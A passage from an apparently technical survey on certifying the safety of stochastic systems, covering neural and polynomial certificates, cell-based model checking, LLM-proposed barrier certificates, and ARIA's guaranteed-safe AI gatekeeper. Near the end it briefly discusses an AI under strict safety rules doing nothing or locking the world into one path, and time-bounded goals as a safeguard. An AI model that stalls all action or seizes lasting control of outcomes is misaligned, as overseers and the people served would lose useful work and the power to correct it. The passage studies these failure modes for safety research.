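A neural network can represent many more functions than a polynomial of low degree. Žikelić and colleagues used one network for V and another for the policy, and alternated between a learner, which trains them, and a verifier, which checks them:

1. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, gives the policy a reasonable start. The reward is 1 at the goal and −1 in unsafe states.
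2. The learner adjusts both networks to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures violations at a collection of sample states. The loss grows when V breaks one of the conditions for a reach-avoid supermartingale.
3. The verifier checks the conditions over the whole state space.
4. If a condition fails somewhere, the verifier adds the offending states to the learner's samples. The learner trains again, and the verifier repeats its check with a finer grid.
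5. The loop ends when every check passes. If that has not happened after three hours, the answer is "unknown".

Letting the policy change during the loop helps. Žikelić and colleagues started from policies with a fifth of the usual pre-training. They found no certificate for any of their three tasks when they trained V alone. Training the policy too let them prove a 96.7 percent probability of safe arrival for the linear system and 80.9 percent for the task with obstacles, but they still found no certificate for the pendulum.

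Step 3 is necessary because a low loss in step 2 does not prove that the conditions hold everywhere. As Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, a standard loss evaluates the network at only finitely many points. If the conditions fail on one ten-millionth of the state space, there is about a 90 percent chance that a million random samples will all miss that region. A system that runs for ever may still reach it. The loss may also stay above zero when V is valid, because it estimates the average of V from samples of the noise.

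### Checking the states between grid points

The verifier cannot test infinitely many states, so it tests a grid of them and requires V to fall by a set margin on average at each grid point. A function has *Lipschitz constant* K if its value changes by at most K times the distance moved. Suppose the expected change in V over one step has Lipschitz constant 20, and every state is within 0.01 of a grid point. The expected change at any state then differs from that at the nearest grid point by at most 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. If V falls by more than 0.2 on average at every grid point, it therefore falls on average at every state.

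For the conditions on starting and unsafe states, the verifier uses *bound propagation*. It takes a box of states and computes, layer by layer, a range that contains every output the network could give for that box. This range is often wider than it needs to be. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, simple bound propagation puts x − x between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. Splitting the states into smaller boxes gives tighter ranges, but checking them all takes longer.

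As with the boxes for controlled invariant sets, the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) measures distance by adding up the differences in all coordinates, so cells must also get narrower as variables are added. If each variable ranges from 0 to 1 and no state may be more than 0.01 from the centre of its cell, the grid needs 10,000 cells for two variables, 3.4 million for three, 1.6 billion for four and about a trillion for five.

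A stronger guarantee also needs a finer grid, because V must be steeper. To prove a 99.9999 percent probability of safe arrival, V must rise from at most 1 at the start to at least a million at the unsafe states. If the start and the unsafe states are a distance of 1 apart, the Lipschitz constant of V is at least 999,999. Badings and colleagues therefore train the network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8.

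They also compute tighter bounds on the networks' Lipschitz constants. Nobody can calculate the exact constant efficiently for large networks, so the usual method multiplies together a bound for each layer. On a small example network, this gives a bound of 10, and their method gives 4.

The table shows the highest probability of safe arrival proved for each task. A result counts if at least eight of ten runs finished within half an hour. The times exclude the policy's initial training.

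| Task | State variables | Probability proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9999% | 42 seconds |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | 99.9999% | 175 seconds |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 seconds |
| Steering past obstacles | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 seconds |
| Triple integrator | 3 | 99.9999% | 454 seconds |
| Planar robot | 3 | 99.99% | 400 seconds |

Without the two improvements, the program took twelve minutes to prove an 80 percent guarantee for the pendulum and could not prove a 90 percent one. The improvements made much stronger guarantees possible but did not remove the exponential growth. In a preliminary test with four state variables, the program proved a 99.99 percent guarantee within 90 minutes, but in only five of ten runs.

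### Training on boxes instead of points

The check can also become part of the training. Kranzlmüller and colleagues do this for systems without noise, and *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) does it for noisy systems in continuous time. Both compute bounds over whole regions of states, and the loss measures the worst violation those bounds allow in each region. If the loss reaches zero and the regions cover all the relevant states, the certificate is valid.

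Kong and colleagues start with a coarse division into boxes. During training, they split the boxes with the largest possible violations and merge neighbouring boxes that pass easily. They tested the method on a family of random processes that can have any number of state variables, and in each test they aimed to prove a 95 percent probability of safe arrival.

| State variables | Boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|
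| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

An earlier method, which trained first and checked afterwards, ran out of memory at three variables after creating 434,186 boxes. But the new method was slower on a two-variable pendulum, taking seven minutes instead of two. Its running time grew 27-fold from four to five variables, and if it grew that much again, six variables would take about five weeks.

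The same method can train a policy together with its certificate. In one test, it used a three-variable model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft and took almost 23 hours to produce a policy for moving from near-hover to forward flight, with a proved success probability of at least 95 percent. Every simulated flight succeeded, so the true probability may be close to 100 percent.

For ten state variables, Kong and colleagues replaced the boxes with random samples. They trained a network in the ordinary way and then adjusted only its last layer. This turns the search into a linear program, a type of problem computers can solve even with a million samples. The number of samples needed is 2(ln(1/δ) + k)/ε, a formula in which the number of state variables does not appear. Here k is the number of adjustable weights, ε is the fraction of the state space where the conditions may fail, and δ is the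 probability that the samples are misleading.

With a million samples, the calculation took 94 seconds, and the conditions held on all but 0.013 percent of the state space, with a one-in-a-billion chance that the sample was misleading. This does not prove safety, because the supermartingale argument needs the conditions to hold at every relevant state, and trajectories could still pass through the remaining 0.013 percent. In every test, at least one sampled state violated a condition before the last layer was adjusted, so ordinary training had not produced a valid certificate.

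### Reusing a value function

Many reinforcement-learning methods already estimate a function that resembles a certificate. The *value function* of a policy gives, for each state, the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that, under suitable rewards, subtracting the value function from a constant gives a certificate.

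Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends at its goal, where it stays forever, and nothing elsewhere. With γ = 0.9, the value at the goal is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The value is 9 one step away, 8.1 two steps away and 7.29 three steps away. Subtracting each value from 10 gives 0, 1, 1.9 and 2.71, so the difference falls with every step towards the goal. If chance affects the robot's moves, the difference still falls on average, provided the robot reaches the goal with probability 1 and the average time to reach it has an upper limit.

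The theorems also cover more complicated tasks, such as repeatedly visiting two places while avoiding a third. They apply only to policies that succeed with probability 1, so they do not provide a certificate for a policy that succeeds 99 percent of the time. They also require a known invariant set that contains every starting state. If that set contains no unsafe states, it already proves safety, so the value function is useful for proving that the system also reaches its goal.

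Abate and colleagues tested the theory on a maze of 20 × 20 squares, where each attempted move goes sideways one time in three. For each of eight tasks, they calculated exact value functions for one policy that succeeds with probability 1 and one that does not. All eight successful policies produced valid certificates, and none of the others did.

They leave open how well this works in continuous state spaces, where a neural network has to approximate the value function and its errors may violate the conditions.

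### Language models that propose certificates

A language model can also generate candidate certificates. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 noise-free systems with one to eight state variables. For 68 of them, the task is to find a policy as well as a barrier certificate.

Their program first looks for a similar problem it has already solved and gives it to the language model as an example. The model generates a formula, which the program tests at 5,000 sample states. If the formula passes, the program uses a *satisfiability solver* to check whether any state breaks one of the conditions. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the certificate is valid. If a check fails, the program gives the model the violated conditions and the model revises the formula, up to four times in each of five rounds.

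| Model | One prompt | Full program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 17 of 100 | 46 of 100 |

Claude Sonnet 4 solved 49 of the problems on its first attempt within the full program. Both models are old as of late 2026, so newer ones would probably do better.

Some of the problems are easy. In one, each step rotates the state (x₁, x₂) a quarter turn around the origin and divides its distance from the origin by 100. The model proposed B = x₁² + x₂² − 0.5, which is negative at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state. B never increases because no step moves the state farther from the origin.

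The ten unsolved problems have complicated dynamics, including mixtures of trigonometric and exponential terms. The language model sometimes failed to find a valid formula for such systems. Even when it proposed a plausible one, the solvers often ran out of time or could not decide whether it was valid, and a better language model would not remove this limit on the solvers.

Other researchers have fine-tuned a language model specifically for the task. In *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026), their model succeeded more often and was more efficient than existing numerical and neural methods.

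### The largest certified systems

For noisy systems with no special structure, the neural methods above can handle up to about five state variables. With more variables, covering the state space takes too many boxes. Much larger systems are feasible if their structure allows a few checks to cover many states.

Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. Competing methods ran out of memory or did not converge. Both networks are *monotone*, meaning that raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. In a monotone traffic model, for example, an extra car on one road never leads to fewer cars on another.

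Suppose one road has between 10 and 20 cars and another has between 5 and 15. To check all these combinations, we need to simulate only the fullest one, with 20 and 15 cars. Every other combination leads to a next state with no more cars on either road. If the certificate is also monotone, its value at that next state is no higher than in the simulated case. We can handle disturbances the same way, by simulating only the largest one.

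This works if adding cars to an unsafe state never makes it safe. Alavi and colleagues prove that such a system is then safe under every allowed disturbance if and only if it has a monotone certificate, so the search can be restricted to monotone functions without excluding any safe system. They design a type of neural network that can represent only monotone functions. Under mild assumptions about the boxes, the number of simulations grows in proportion to the number of state variables.

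The method handles disturbances within a known range and gives no probabilities, so it cannot replace a supermartingale when noise is unbounded. Many systems are not monotone, because raising one variable lowers another. For example, more predators leave fewer prey. Mathematicians can embed any such system in a larger monotone one, but the larger system generally allows behaviour that the original does not, so the proof may fail even though the original is safe.

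## How far are the bounds from the true probability of failure?

A valid certificate proves an upper bound on the escape probability, but the true probability may be far lower. For the tilt-rotor aircraft, Kong and colleagues proved a success probability of at least 95 percent, yet every simulated flight succeeded. Nobody can calculate the true probability for that aircraft, but we can for the machine with zero to five faults.

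### The exact answer for the faulty machine

Let p(x) be the probability that a machine with x faults ever breaks. Then p(0) = 0, because the machine has shut down for good, and p(5) = 1. From one to four faults, a step adds a fault with probability 1/4 and removes one with probability 3/4, so

p(x) = ¼ p(x + 1) + ¾ p(x − 1).

Rearranging gives p(x + 1) − p(x) = 3 (p(x) − p(x − 1)), so each further fault raises p by three times as much as the previous one. The five rises are in the ratio 1 : 3 : 9 : 27 : 81 and add up to 1, so the first is 1/121. A machine that starts with one fault therefore breaks with probability 1/121, about 0.83 percent.

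The simplest certificate is V = x, the number of faults. It is valid because x falls by ½ per step on average, but its bound is 1/5, or 20 percent. This is about 24 times the true probability. The certificate V = 3ˣ gives a bound of 3/243, about 1.2 percent, and V = 3ˣ − 1 gives 2/242, about 0.8 percent, which equals the true probability.

### Where the slack comes from

We can work out why the other bounds are too high. V starts at V(1). It loses part of this value through its average decreases along the way, and the rest is its average value when the machine stops. In symbols,

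V(1) = average total decrease + V(5) p(1) + V(0) (1 − p(1)).

If we divide both sides by V(5), the left side is the certificate's bound and the right side is the true probability p(1) plus two nonnegative terms. The table includes 3ˣ + x, which we used earlier to prove that the machine reaches its safe stop.

| Certificate | Bound | True probability | Added by average decreases | Added by the value at the safe stop |
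|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 20.0% | 0.8% | 19.2% | 0 |
| 3ˣ + x | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 3ˣ | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0 | 0.4% |
| 3ˣ − 1 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0 | 0 |

The bound from V = x is loose because the function has the wrong shape. It gives 20 percent for any machine in which repairs are at least as likely as new faults, however much likelier they are. The bound from 3ˣ is loose only because 3ˣ equals 1 rather than 0 at the safe stop.

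The bound is also looser when the certificate must fall by a minimum average amount at each step, a margin that grid-based verifiers need for checking. The margin raises the bound by the required fall per step times the average length of a run, divided by the certificate's value at the unsafe states. For 3ˣ + x, the margin of ½ adds little because a run lasts only about two steps. If runs lasted 1,000 steps on average, V would have to start at 500 or more with the same margin. The unsafe value would then have to be at least 50,000 for the margin to add no more than one percentage point to the bound.

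Overshoot is another source of slack, although it does not affect this machine, whose faults arrive one at a time. Suppose a gambler stakes all her 10 coins on a 1-in-200 chance of being paid 2,000. Ville's inequality bounds her chance of reaching 1,000 coins by 1 percent, which is double the true chance of 0.5 percent because a win takes her to double the target. We can remove this slack by counting any fortune above 1,000 as 1,000. Her average after the bet is then 5 coins, so V can start at 5 instead of 10, and the bound becomes exact. This correction is unavailable if V must be a polynomial, because a polynomial cannot level off at 1,000.

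Chen and colleagues found a related problem in certificates for a fixed number of steps. The usual proof makes the bound hold even at unsafe states, where failure has already happened, which needlessly restricts the certificate's parameters. They relax the restriction and get tighter bounds.

### The smallest certificate

The true escape probability is itself a certificate. It is never negative and equals 1 at every unsafe state. Its average after one step equals its current value, because the chance of failing from a state is the average of the chances from the possible next states. By Ville's inequality, any other certificate that is at least 1 at the unsafe states is at least as large everywhere, so the escape probability is the smallest valid certificate. For the machine, it is (3ˣ − 1)/242.

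So a certificate without slack always exists, even if nobody can write down a formula for it. This is a *converse theorem*, because it reverses the ordinary theorem that a system with a certificate is safe. *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (2024) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for an infinite horizon by relaxing the equation for the exact probability, like the one for p(x) above, to an inequality.

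Later results extend the converse to harder cases. The earlier theorem treated each starting state separately, but proving that a system reaches a goal from a whole set of starting states needs one certificate that works for all of them. *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) proves the converse for such sets. For continuous time and a finite horizon, *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) proves that a polynomial certificate exists whenever the probability of leaving the safe set stays strictly below the required limit for all starting states.

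*Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) covers a much wider class of properties, those that do not change if we add or delete a finite number of steps at the start of a run, such as "the machine has zero faults infinitely often". In its proofs, a supermartingale bounds the probability of leaving some region, and a second certificate shows that a run that stays in the region has the property with probability 1. For any margin, there is a region that gives a bound within that margin of the true probability. If the system has finitely many states, some region gives the exact probability.

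They illustrate this with a gambler who wins each one-coin bet with probability 0.51 and stops only if she is ruined. Starting with 10 coins, she is ruined with probability (49/51)¹⁰, about 0.6703. To prove a lower bound on this probability, they choose a ceiling y and count every run that reaches y coins as one that avoids ruin. They need the ceiling because the second part of the proof must show that the game ends, and without it her fortune might grow for ever. The bound is lower than the true probability because in a few of the runs that reach y, she loses everything later.

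| Ceiling y | Proved lower bound on ruin |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 0.6702 |
| True value | 0.6703 |

A tight certificate can be hard to find even when a theorem proves that one exists. Abate and colleagues search for polynomial certificates, and in one example their bounds tighten as the degree rises from 2 to 5. They warn that seeking arbitrarily tight bounds is often impractical because it requires so much computation.

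Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues (2026) prove a result about *ω-regular* properties, which include safety, arrival at a goal, and patterns such as "every fault is eventually followed by a repair". If a system has such a property with probability 1, a certificate of their kind exists that proves it. If the probability is lower, a certificate exists that proves a bound within any chosen error of the true probability.

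One example is a casino that lends money without limit. A gambler there bets on a coin that is fair while she is solvent but slightly unfavourable to her while she is in debt. With probability 1 she eventually falls into debt and stays there for ever, although nobody can say by when.

The completeness result applies to systems whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, such as fortunes in whole coins. It does not cover a drone with a continuous position. The paper's method of breaking a property into simpler parts works for continuous states, but its complete proof rules for reaching a region do not. The rules of motion must also be known and stay the same over time.

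### Dividing the state space into cells

We can also compute the escape probability directly, by *dynamic programming*. For the machine, we fix p at 0 for zero faults and at 1 for five faults, and guess its value for each number in between. We then repeatedly replace each of these in-between values with ¼ of the value for one more fault plus ¾ of the value for one fewer.

If the guess is 0 everywhere except at five faults, then after n rounds the value at one fault is the probability of breaking within n steps. This probability rises from 0.39 percent after 4 rounds to 0.825 percent after 20. These numbers approach the true probability from below, so none of them is a safe bound. If we instead start from a certificate, every round gives another valid certificate that is at least as tight. Starting from x/5, the bound falls from 20 percent to 10, 7.5 and then 5 percent, and reaches 0.84 percent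 after 20 rounds.

A system with continuous states has too many values to update one by one. *Probabilistic model checking* therefore divides the safe set into cells and treats each as a single state. Suppose a point on a line moves at each step by a normally distributed distance with a standard deviation of 0.1. From the cell between 0 and 0.1, the chance of landing between 0.1 and 0.2 is 14 percent if the point starts at the left end and 34 percent if it starts at the right. The model contains this range instead of a single probability. It is called an *interval Markov chain*, or an *interval Markov decision process* if the policy still has to be chosen.

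In each round, the computer assumes the worst probabilities that the ranges allow. For example, a cell might lead to three places:

- an unsafe state, with probability between 0 and 2 percent
- a risky cell, whose failure probability is 30 percent, with probability between 14 and 34 percent
- a calm cell, whose failure probability is 5 percent, with probability between 50 and 90 percent

The worst case gives 2 percent to the unsafe state, 34 percent to the risky cell and 64 percent to the calm one, so the failure probability is 15.4 percent. The best case gives 0, 14 and 86 percent, so the failure probability is 8.5 percent. The true value lies between these two bounds, so neither is off by more than the gap between them. Smaller cells have narrower ranges of transition probabilities, and for a fixed number of steps the bounds converge to the true probability as the cells shrink.

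A guarantee without a time limit is harder to get from cells. If the ranges allow a small risk of reaching an unsafe state from every cell, then in the worst case that risk recurs forever and failure becomes certain. For the bound on the probability of failure to stay below 1, some group of safe cells must have an upper limit of exactly zero on the probability of leaving it.

### Published comparisons

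Luca Laurenti and Morteza Lahijanian show in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* that certificates and cells are two ways of approximating the same dynamic programming calculation. They compare the two methods on the moving point just described, which starts between −0.25 and 0.25 and must stay between −1 and 1 for ten steps.

| Method | Upper bound on the probability of failure |
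|---|---|
| Polynomial certificate, degree 2 | 99.9% |
| Polynomial certificate, degree 4 | 17.3% |
| Polynomial certificate, degree 12 or 16 | 16.1% |
| Neural-network certificate | 19.8% |
| 20 cells | 24.9% |
| 100 cells | 2.5% |
| True probability | 1.2% |

The polynomial bound stops improving at 16.1 percent because of the allowance β for a rise in V. At each of the ten steps, the bound adds the largest average rise anywhere in the safe set, although the point is rarely where the rise is largest. A certificate without a time limit has β equal to zero, which removes this slack, but no such certificate can give a useful bound here because Gaussian noise makes the point certain to leave the safe set eventually.

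Cells give tighter bounds than a certificate but require more computation. A certificate needs one optimisation, whereas cells need a small one for each cell at each step. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

*Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches by dividing the safe set into cells and using a certificate that is constant on each one. The table gives the highest lower bound that each kind of certificate could prove on the probability of staying safe for ten steps.

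| System | State variables | Constant on cells | Neural network | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9% | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| Linear system with two obstacles | 2 | 93.8% | 93.6% | 7.5% |
| Wheeled robot | 4 | 99.8% | Not tested | 0% |
| Drone | 6 | 91.2% | Not tested | 90.0% |
| Drone with obstacles | 6 | 90.0% | Not tested | 0% |
| Drone | 8 | 56.0% | Not tested | 0% |

The obstacles in the second row are squares 0.04 wide. A polynomial certificate has to rise to 1 at each obstacle and drop again right beside it. The degree-30 polynomial could not do this and stayed at 1 or above almost everywhere. At degree 34, the computer ran out of its 128 gigabytes of memory. A piecewise constant certificate takes the value 1 on the cells that touch an obstacle. With 5,890 cells, the fastest version took about five minutes to prove a bound of 92.9 percent, while the neural network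 took an hour to prove the same bound.

The drone with eight variables took 128,000 cells and almost 11 hours of optimisation. Its bound of 56 percent may reflect a dangerous drone or a coarse grid, and we can't tell which from the bound alone.

Software can matter as much as the method. The program PRoTECT (Wooding, Horbanov and Lavaei, 2024) searches for polynomial certificates of several degrees in parallel. If the system has noise, the user must enter a time horizon, because the program's bound grows with the number of steps. Without noise, any certificate it finds holds forever. In *StochasticBarrier.jl*, Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) compared PRoTECT with their own program, again over ten steps. Each entry gives the proved probability of staying safe and the time taken.

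| System | Degree | PRoTECT | StochasticBarrier.jl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable linear system | 4 | 94%, 1.5 s | 94%, 0.02 s |
| Two water tanks | 4 | 0%, 2.4 s | 50%, 0.14 s |
| Two water tanks | 8 | No certificate, 54 s | 100%, 0.16 s |
| Thermostat | 4 | No certificate, 0.6 s | 9%, 0.05 s |
| Thermostat | 6 | No certificate, 0.8 s | 100%, 0.08 s |
| Oscillator | 8 | No certificate, 169 s | 0%, 3.7 s |
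| Oscillator | 12 | No certificate, 92 min | 100%, 77 s |

The 100 percent figures are rounded. The thermostat's bound rose from 9 percent to almost 100 percent when the degree increased from 4 to 6, although the thermostat was the same. A poor result at one degree is therefore weak evidence that a system is dangerous.

These comparisons come from the developers of one of the competing methods. ARCH, an annual friendly competition, brings together tools from many groups, but making them comparable has been difficult. Its 2023 report, *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report Stochastic Models*, describes the tools for noisy systems as early-stage and collects minimal benchmarks that all of them can run. The 2025 report, *Stochastic Models*, adds simplified benchmarks for tools that nobody could compare directly before.

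All the direct comparisons above are for ten steps, so we can infer little from them about how tight the bounds are when there is no time limit. The gambler's ruin is a better guide to bounds without a time limit, but it is a simple example with a known answer.

### When a loose bound is good enough

A loose bound never understates the risk, so its looseness matters only if it changes a decision. If a regulator accepts a 5 percent chance that the faulty machine ever breaks, the certificate 3ˣ is good enough, but V = x would lead the regulator to reject a safe machine. If the limit is 1 percent, 3ˣ fails as well, and only the exact certificate shows that the machine qualifies. For the moving point, no certificate in the table gives a bound that meets a limit of 5 percent over ten steps, although the true risk is 1.2 percent.

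A certificate does not always have to be exact to prove a strict limit. Suppose repairs are 100 times as likely as new faults, instead of three times. The certificate 100ˣ then gives a bound of one in 100 million, which is about 1 percent above the true value. The bound is this close because the certificate's value at the safe stop is a hundredth of its value at one fault, instead of a third. The certificate V = x still gives a bound of 20 percent.

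Loose bounds are a poor basis for choosing between systems. In a second machine, repairs are only twice as likely as new faults. It breaks with probability 1/31, or 3.2 percent, and the certificate 2ˣ gives a bound of 6.3 percent. An engineer who used V = x for the first machine and 2ˣ for the second would prefer the second, even though it is about four times as likely to break. A similar problem can arise when a computer designs the policy. Laurenti and Lahijanian point out that a policy chosen to improve a certificate's finite-horizon bound is generally not the safest one.

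A lower bound on the probability of failure helps to show whether a high upper bound comes from a dangerous system or a loose certificate. Cells provide a lower bound, and *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) derives certificates that provide one for a fixed number of steps. If the lower bound is above the regulator's limit, the system is too dangerous. If the limit lies between the two bounds, the engineer needs smaller cells or a better certificate to determine whether the system meets it.

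## Do guaranteed-safe AI proposals drop the time limit, and what if the world model is wrong?

The risk bound in a valid certificate is never too low, provided the world model is right. An engineer can check the model of the faulty machine by hand. But supporters of guaranteed safe AI want certificates for systems that balance power grids or plan clinical trials. The world models for those systems are much more likely to contain an error, and the systems may run for decades.

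### What the proposals ask for

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, runs a programme to put these ideas into practice. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, proposes a "gatekeeper", an AI that lets an autonomous agent act only within agreed limits. The thesis lists barrier certificates and reach-avoid supermartingales among useful certificates, and neither kind needs a time limit. But the properties to be proved have a start and an end: if condition A holds at time t₀, then condition B holds at time t₁ with a probability in a stated range. The proposal also includes policies with "finite-horizon safety guarantees" and a backup policy that stays safe in a wider variety of situations.

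Statements with an end time can still combine into a guarantee with no time limit. If A and B are the same condition and the probability is 1, each interval ends in the condition that the next one starts from, so we can chain intervals forever. This is the induction behind an invariant set. With a probability below 1, the overall guarantee weakens with each added interval.

Dalrymple and colleagues leave the choice of time horizon to whoever deploys the system. An operator could let an AI run with no end date, or approve it for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier has approved it again. They favour shorter periods because the verifier then has less to prove.

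Like a plan in predictive control, such a permit has to end in a state from which the backup can keep the system safe. Switching the controller off may not be enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose controller should not be disabled while the car is moving. If each permit carries some risk, the risks add up, as they did with the heater's daily guarantees.

An AI's effects can also outlast its permit. For example, a bridge it designed could collapse twenty years after the AI shuts down. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include all potential future effects that matter to the safety specification, and set no end date. So a short permit limits how long the AI acts, but the verifier may still have to check effects much further into the future.

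ARIA's programme has since cancelled its machine-learning area, which included the work on finite-horizon policies, and moved that area's £18 million into tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier AI had advanced so fast that it made more sense to build better tools than to train specialised AI systems to use them. A new version of the thesis followed in May 2026, under a new programme director. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann still counts barrier functions and reach-avoid supermartingales as evidence that a system meets its specification. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity.

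A time limit is less of a problem in software. The rules of a programming language define exactly what each step does, so an inductive invariant holds at every later step, as long as the hardware follows those rules.

### One catastrophe per millennium

In an online discussion of the 2024 paper, Dalrymple gave one catastrophic event per millennium as an example of a reasonable risk threshold. This is a rate, so nobody can meet it just by choosing a short horizon. It corresponds to a chance of at least one such event of about 0.1 percent in a year, 10 percent in a century and 63 percent in a millennium.

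For an agent that acts once a second, the threshold allows a risk of about 3 in 100 billion per step. To show with 95 percent confidence that the risk is this low, using observation alone, we would have to watch the agent for about 3,000 years, or 3,000 independent copies for one year, without a catastrophe. A proof could establish it much sooner, but only if the world model is accurate to a similar degree.

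A critic in the same discussion worried that an AI under strict safety rules would either do nothing or lock the world into whichever path its specification rated least harmful. Dalrymple agreed that doing nothing was the most likely way for the approach to fail. He proposed time-bounded utility functions as a fail-safe against lock-in. An AI with such a function gives no weight to anything after a set date, so it has no reason to control the world beyond then. The critic asked whether this would also remove any assurance about outcomes after that date.

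If the safety specification expired on the same date as the AI's goal, the AI could meet every requirement and still leave behind a disaster due the next day, much as the car with a two-step plan reached the stop line still moving. Alternatively, the goal could end on a set date while the specification still requires the AI to leave the world in a state from which people can keep it safe. That requirement serves as a terminal set, but checking it needs a model of what people will do afterwards.

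### A model that is wrong now and then

In a footnote about proofs that cover n steps, Dalrymple and colleagues let ε be the highest chance that the model is wrong at a step, given that it has been right until then. The chance that the model is right at all n steps is then at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, by the same kind of arithmetic as for the heater's relay. As long as the model has been right at every step so far, the real system has done something the model allows, so the proof applies.

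For an agent that acts once a minute, with ε = 1 in 100,000, the formula gives 65 percent after 30 days and 0.5 percent after a year. Our confidence in the proof therefore falls towards zero over time, even if the proof has no time limit.

The footnote describes errors that can occur afresh at every step, but many errors concern a fixed fact. For example, an engineer may be unsure whether a pipe can withstand a certain pressure, and the answer is the same every day. If the engineer is 99 percent sure that it can, and the rest of the model is right, then the engineer can be 99 percent confident in a guarantee with no time limit, over any length of time. Whether model error brings back the time limit therefore depends on whether the doubt is about a fixed fact or about something that can go wrong repeatedly.

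### How an error changes the bound

The footnote treats a model as either right or wrong at each step, but often a model's probabilities are slightly off at every step. We can calculate how this affects a supermartingale certificate.

The certificate V can be scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and equal 1 at every unsafe state. The model's L1 error at a state is the sum, over all possible next states, of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the true ones. If this error is at most η at every state, then the model puts at most η/2 of the probability in the wrong place, because the total excess equals the total shortfall. In the worst case, the model puts that probability on states where V is 0 when it belongs on states where V is 1, so the true expected value of V is η/2 higher than the model's.

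If V does not rise on average in the model, it therefore rises by at most η/2 per step in reality, and the c-martingale argument gives

P(failure within T steps) ≤ V(start) + T × η/2.

The faulty machine shows how crude this bound can be. In the model, the chance of a new fault is 0.25 per step. If the true chance is 0.3, the chance of a repair is 0.7 instead of 0.75, so η = 0.1 and η/2 = 0.05. With V = (3ˣ − 1)/242, the bound starts at 0.8 percent, grows by five percentage points per step and is useless after 20 steps. The true probability that this machine ever breaks is only 2 percent.

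The bound V(start) still holds for all time if the certificate has enough slack. If V falls by at least η/2 on average at each step in the model, the model's error can at most cancel that fall, so V is still a supermartingale in reality.

For the machine, we can use V = (2ˣ − 1)/31. In the model, 2ˣ falls by an eighth of its value per step on average, so V falls by at least 0.008 on average from any state with one to four faults. The certificate therefore remains valid under any error at those states that misplaces up to 0.8 percent of the probability, even one that lets the machine jump straight from one fault to five. However, the bound is looser, at 3.2 percent instead of 0.8 percent.

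V starts at 0.032 and cannot go below zero, so it can fall by 0.008 per step for only four steps on average, by which time the machine must have stopped. Like a reach-avoid supermartingale, this kind of slack therefore works only for systems that reach a safe stop, and not for a power grid that has to run indefinitely.

### Errors about what is possible

The safe stop relies on the assumption that the machine stays off once it has zero faults. Suppose the real machine switches itself back on with probability one in a million per step. This error is 50,000 times smaller than the one in the fault rate, but it does far more damage to the guarantee without a time limit, because the machine keeps starting new repair jobs forever and is certain to break eventually, after about 120 million steps on average.

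So a guarantee for all time can hold despite large errors about how likely events are, but perhaps not despite a tiny error about which events are possible. Wu and colleagues make use of this tolerance for errors in probability. A robustly invariant set depends on the rules of motion and on which disturbances are possible, but not on how likely they are. An engineer can therefore compute the set without knowing the probabilities, and it stays invariant if they change from year to year.

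As with the limit on the drone's gusts, data alone cannot show that a restart is impossible. The engineer needs a physical reason, such as an unplugged power cable.

Even a good reason to trust a world model can turn out to be wrong. For example, a model of a computer may assume that a program cannot change memory it has no permission to write to. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. They propose extending the proofs to cover the hardware, which replaces the original assumptions with ones that should be harder to break.

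How we measure the error also matters. Even a small L1 error allows a small probability of any outcome, including a jump to an unsafe state. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) uses the ∞-Wasserstein distance instead. If this distance is at most β, we can turn the model's distribution into the true one by moving each outcome by at most β. For example, if β is 10 centimetres, every gust might push the system up to 10 centimetres further than the model predicts, but none could push it a metre further. The method looks for a time to switch to a backup policy so that the system reaches a safe set within a finite horizon and then stays there. An invariant set with a large enough margin for the extra 10 centimetres remains invariant, but no margin protects it against an L1 error that allows jumps of any size.

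### One certificate for many models

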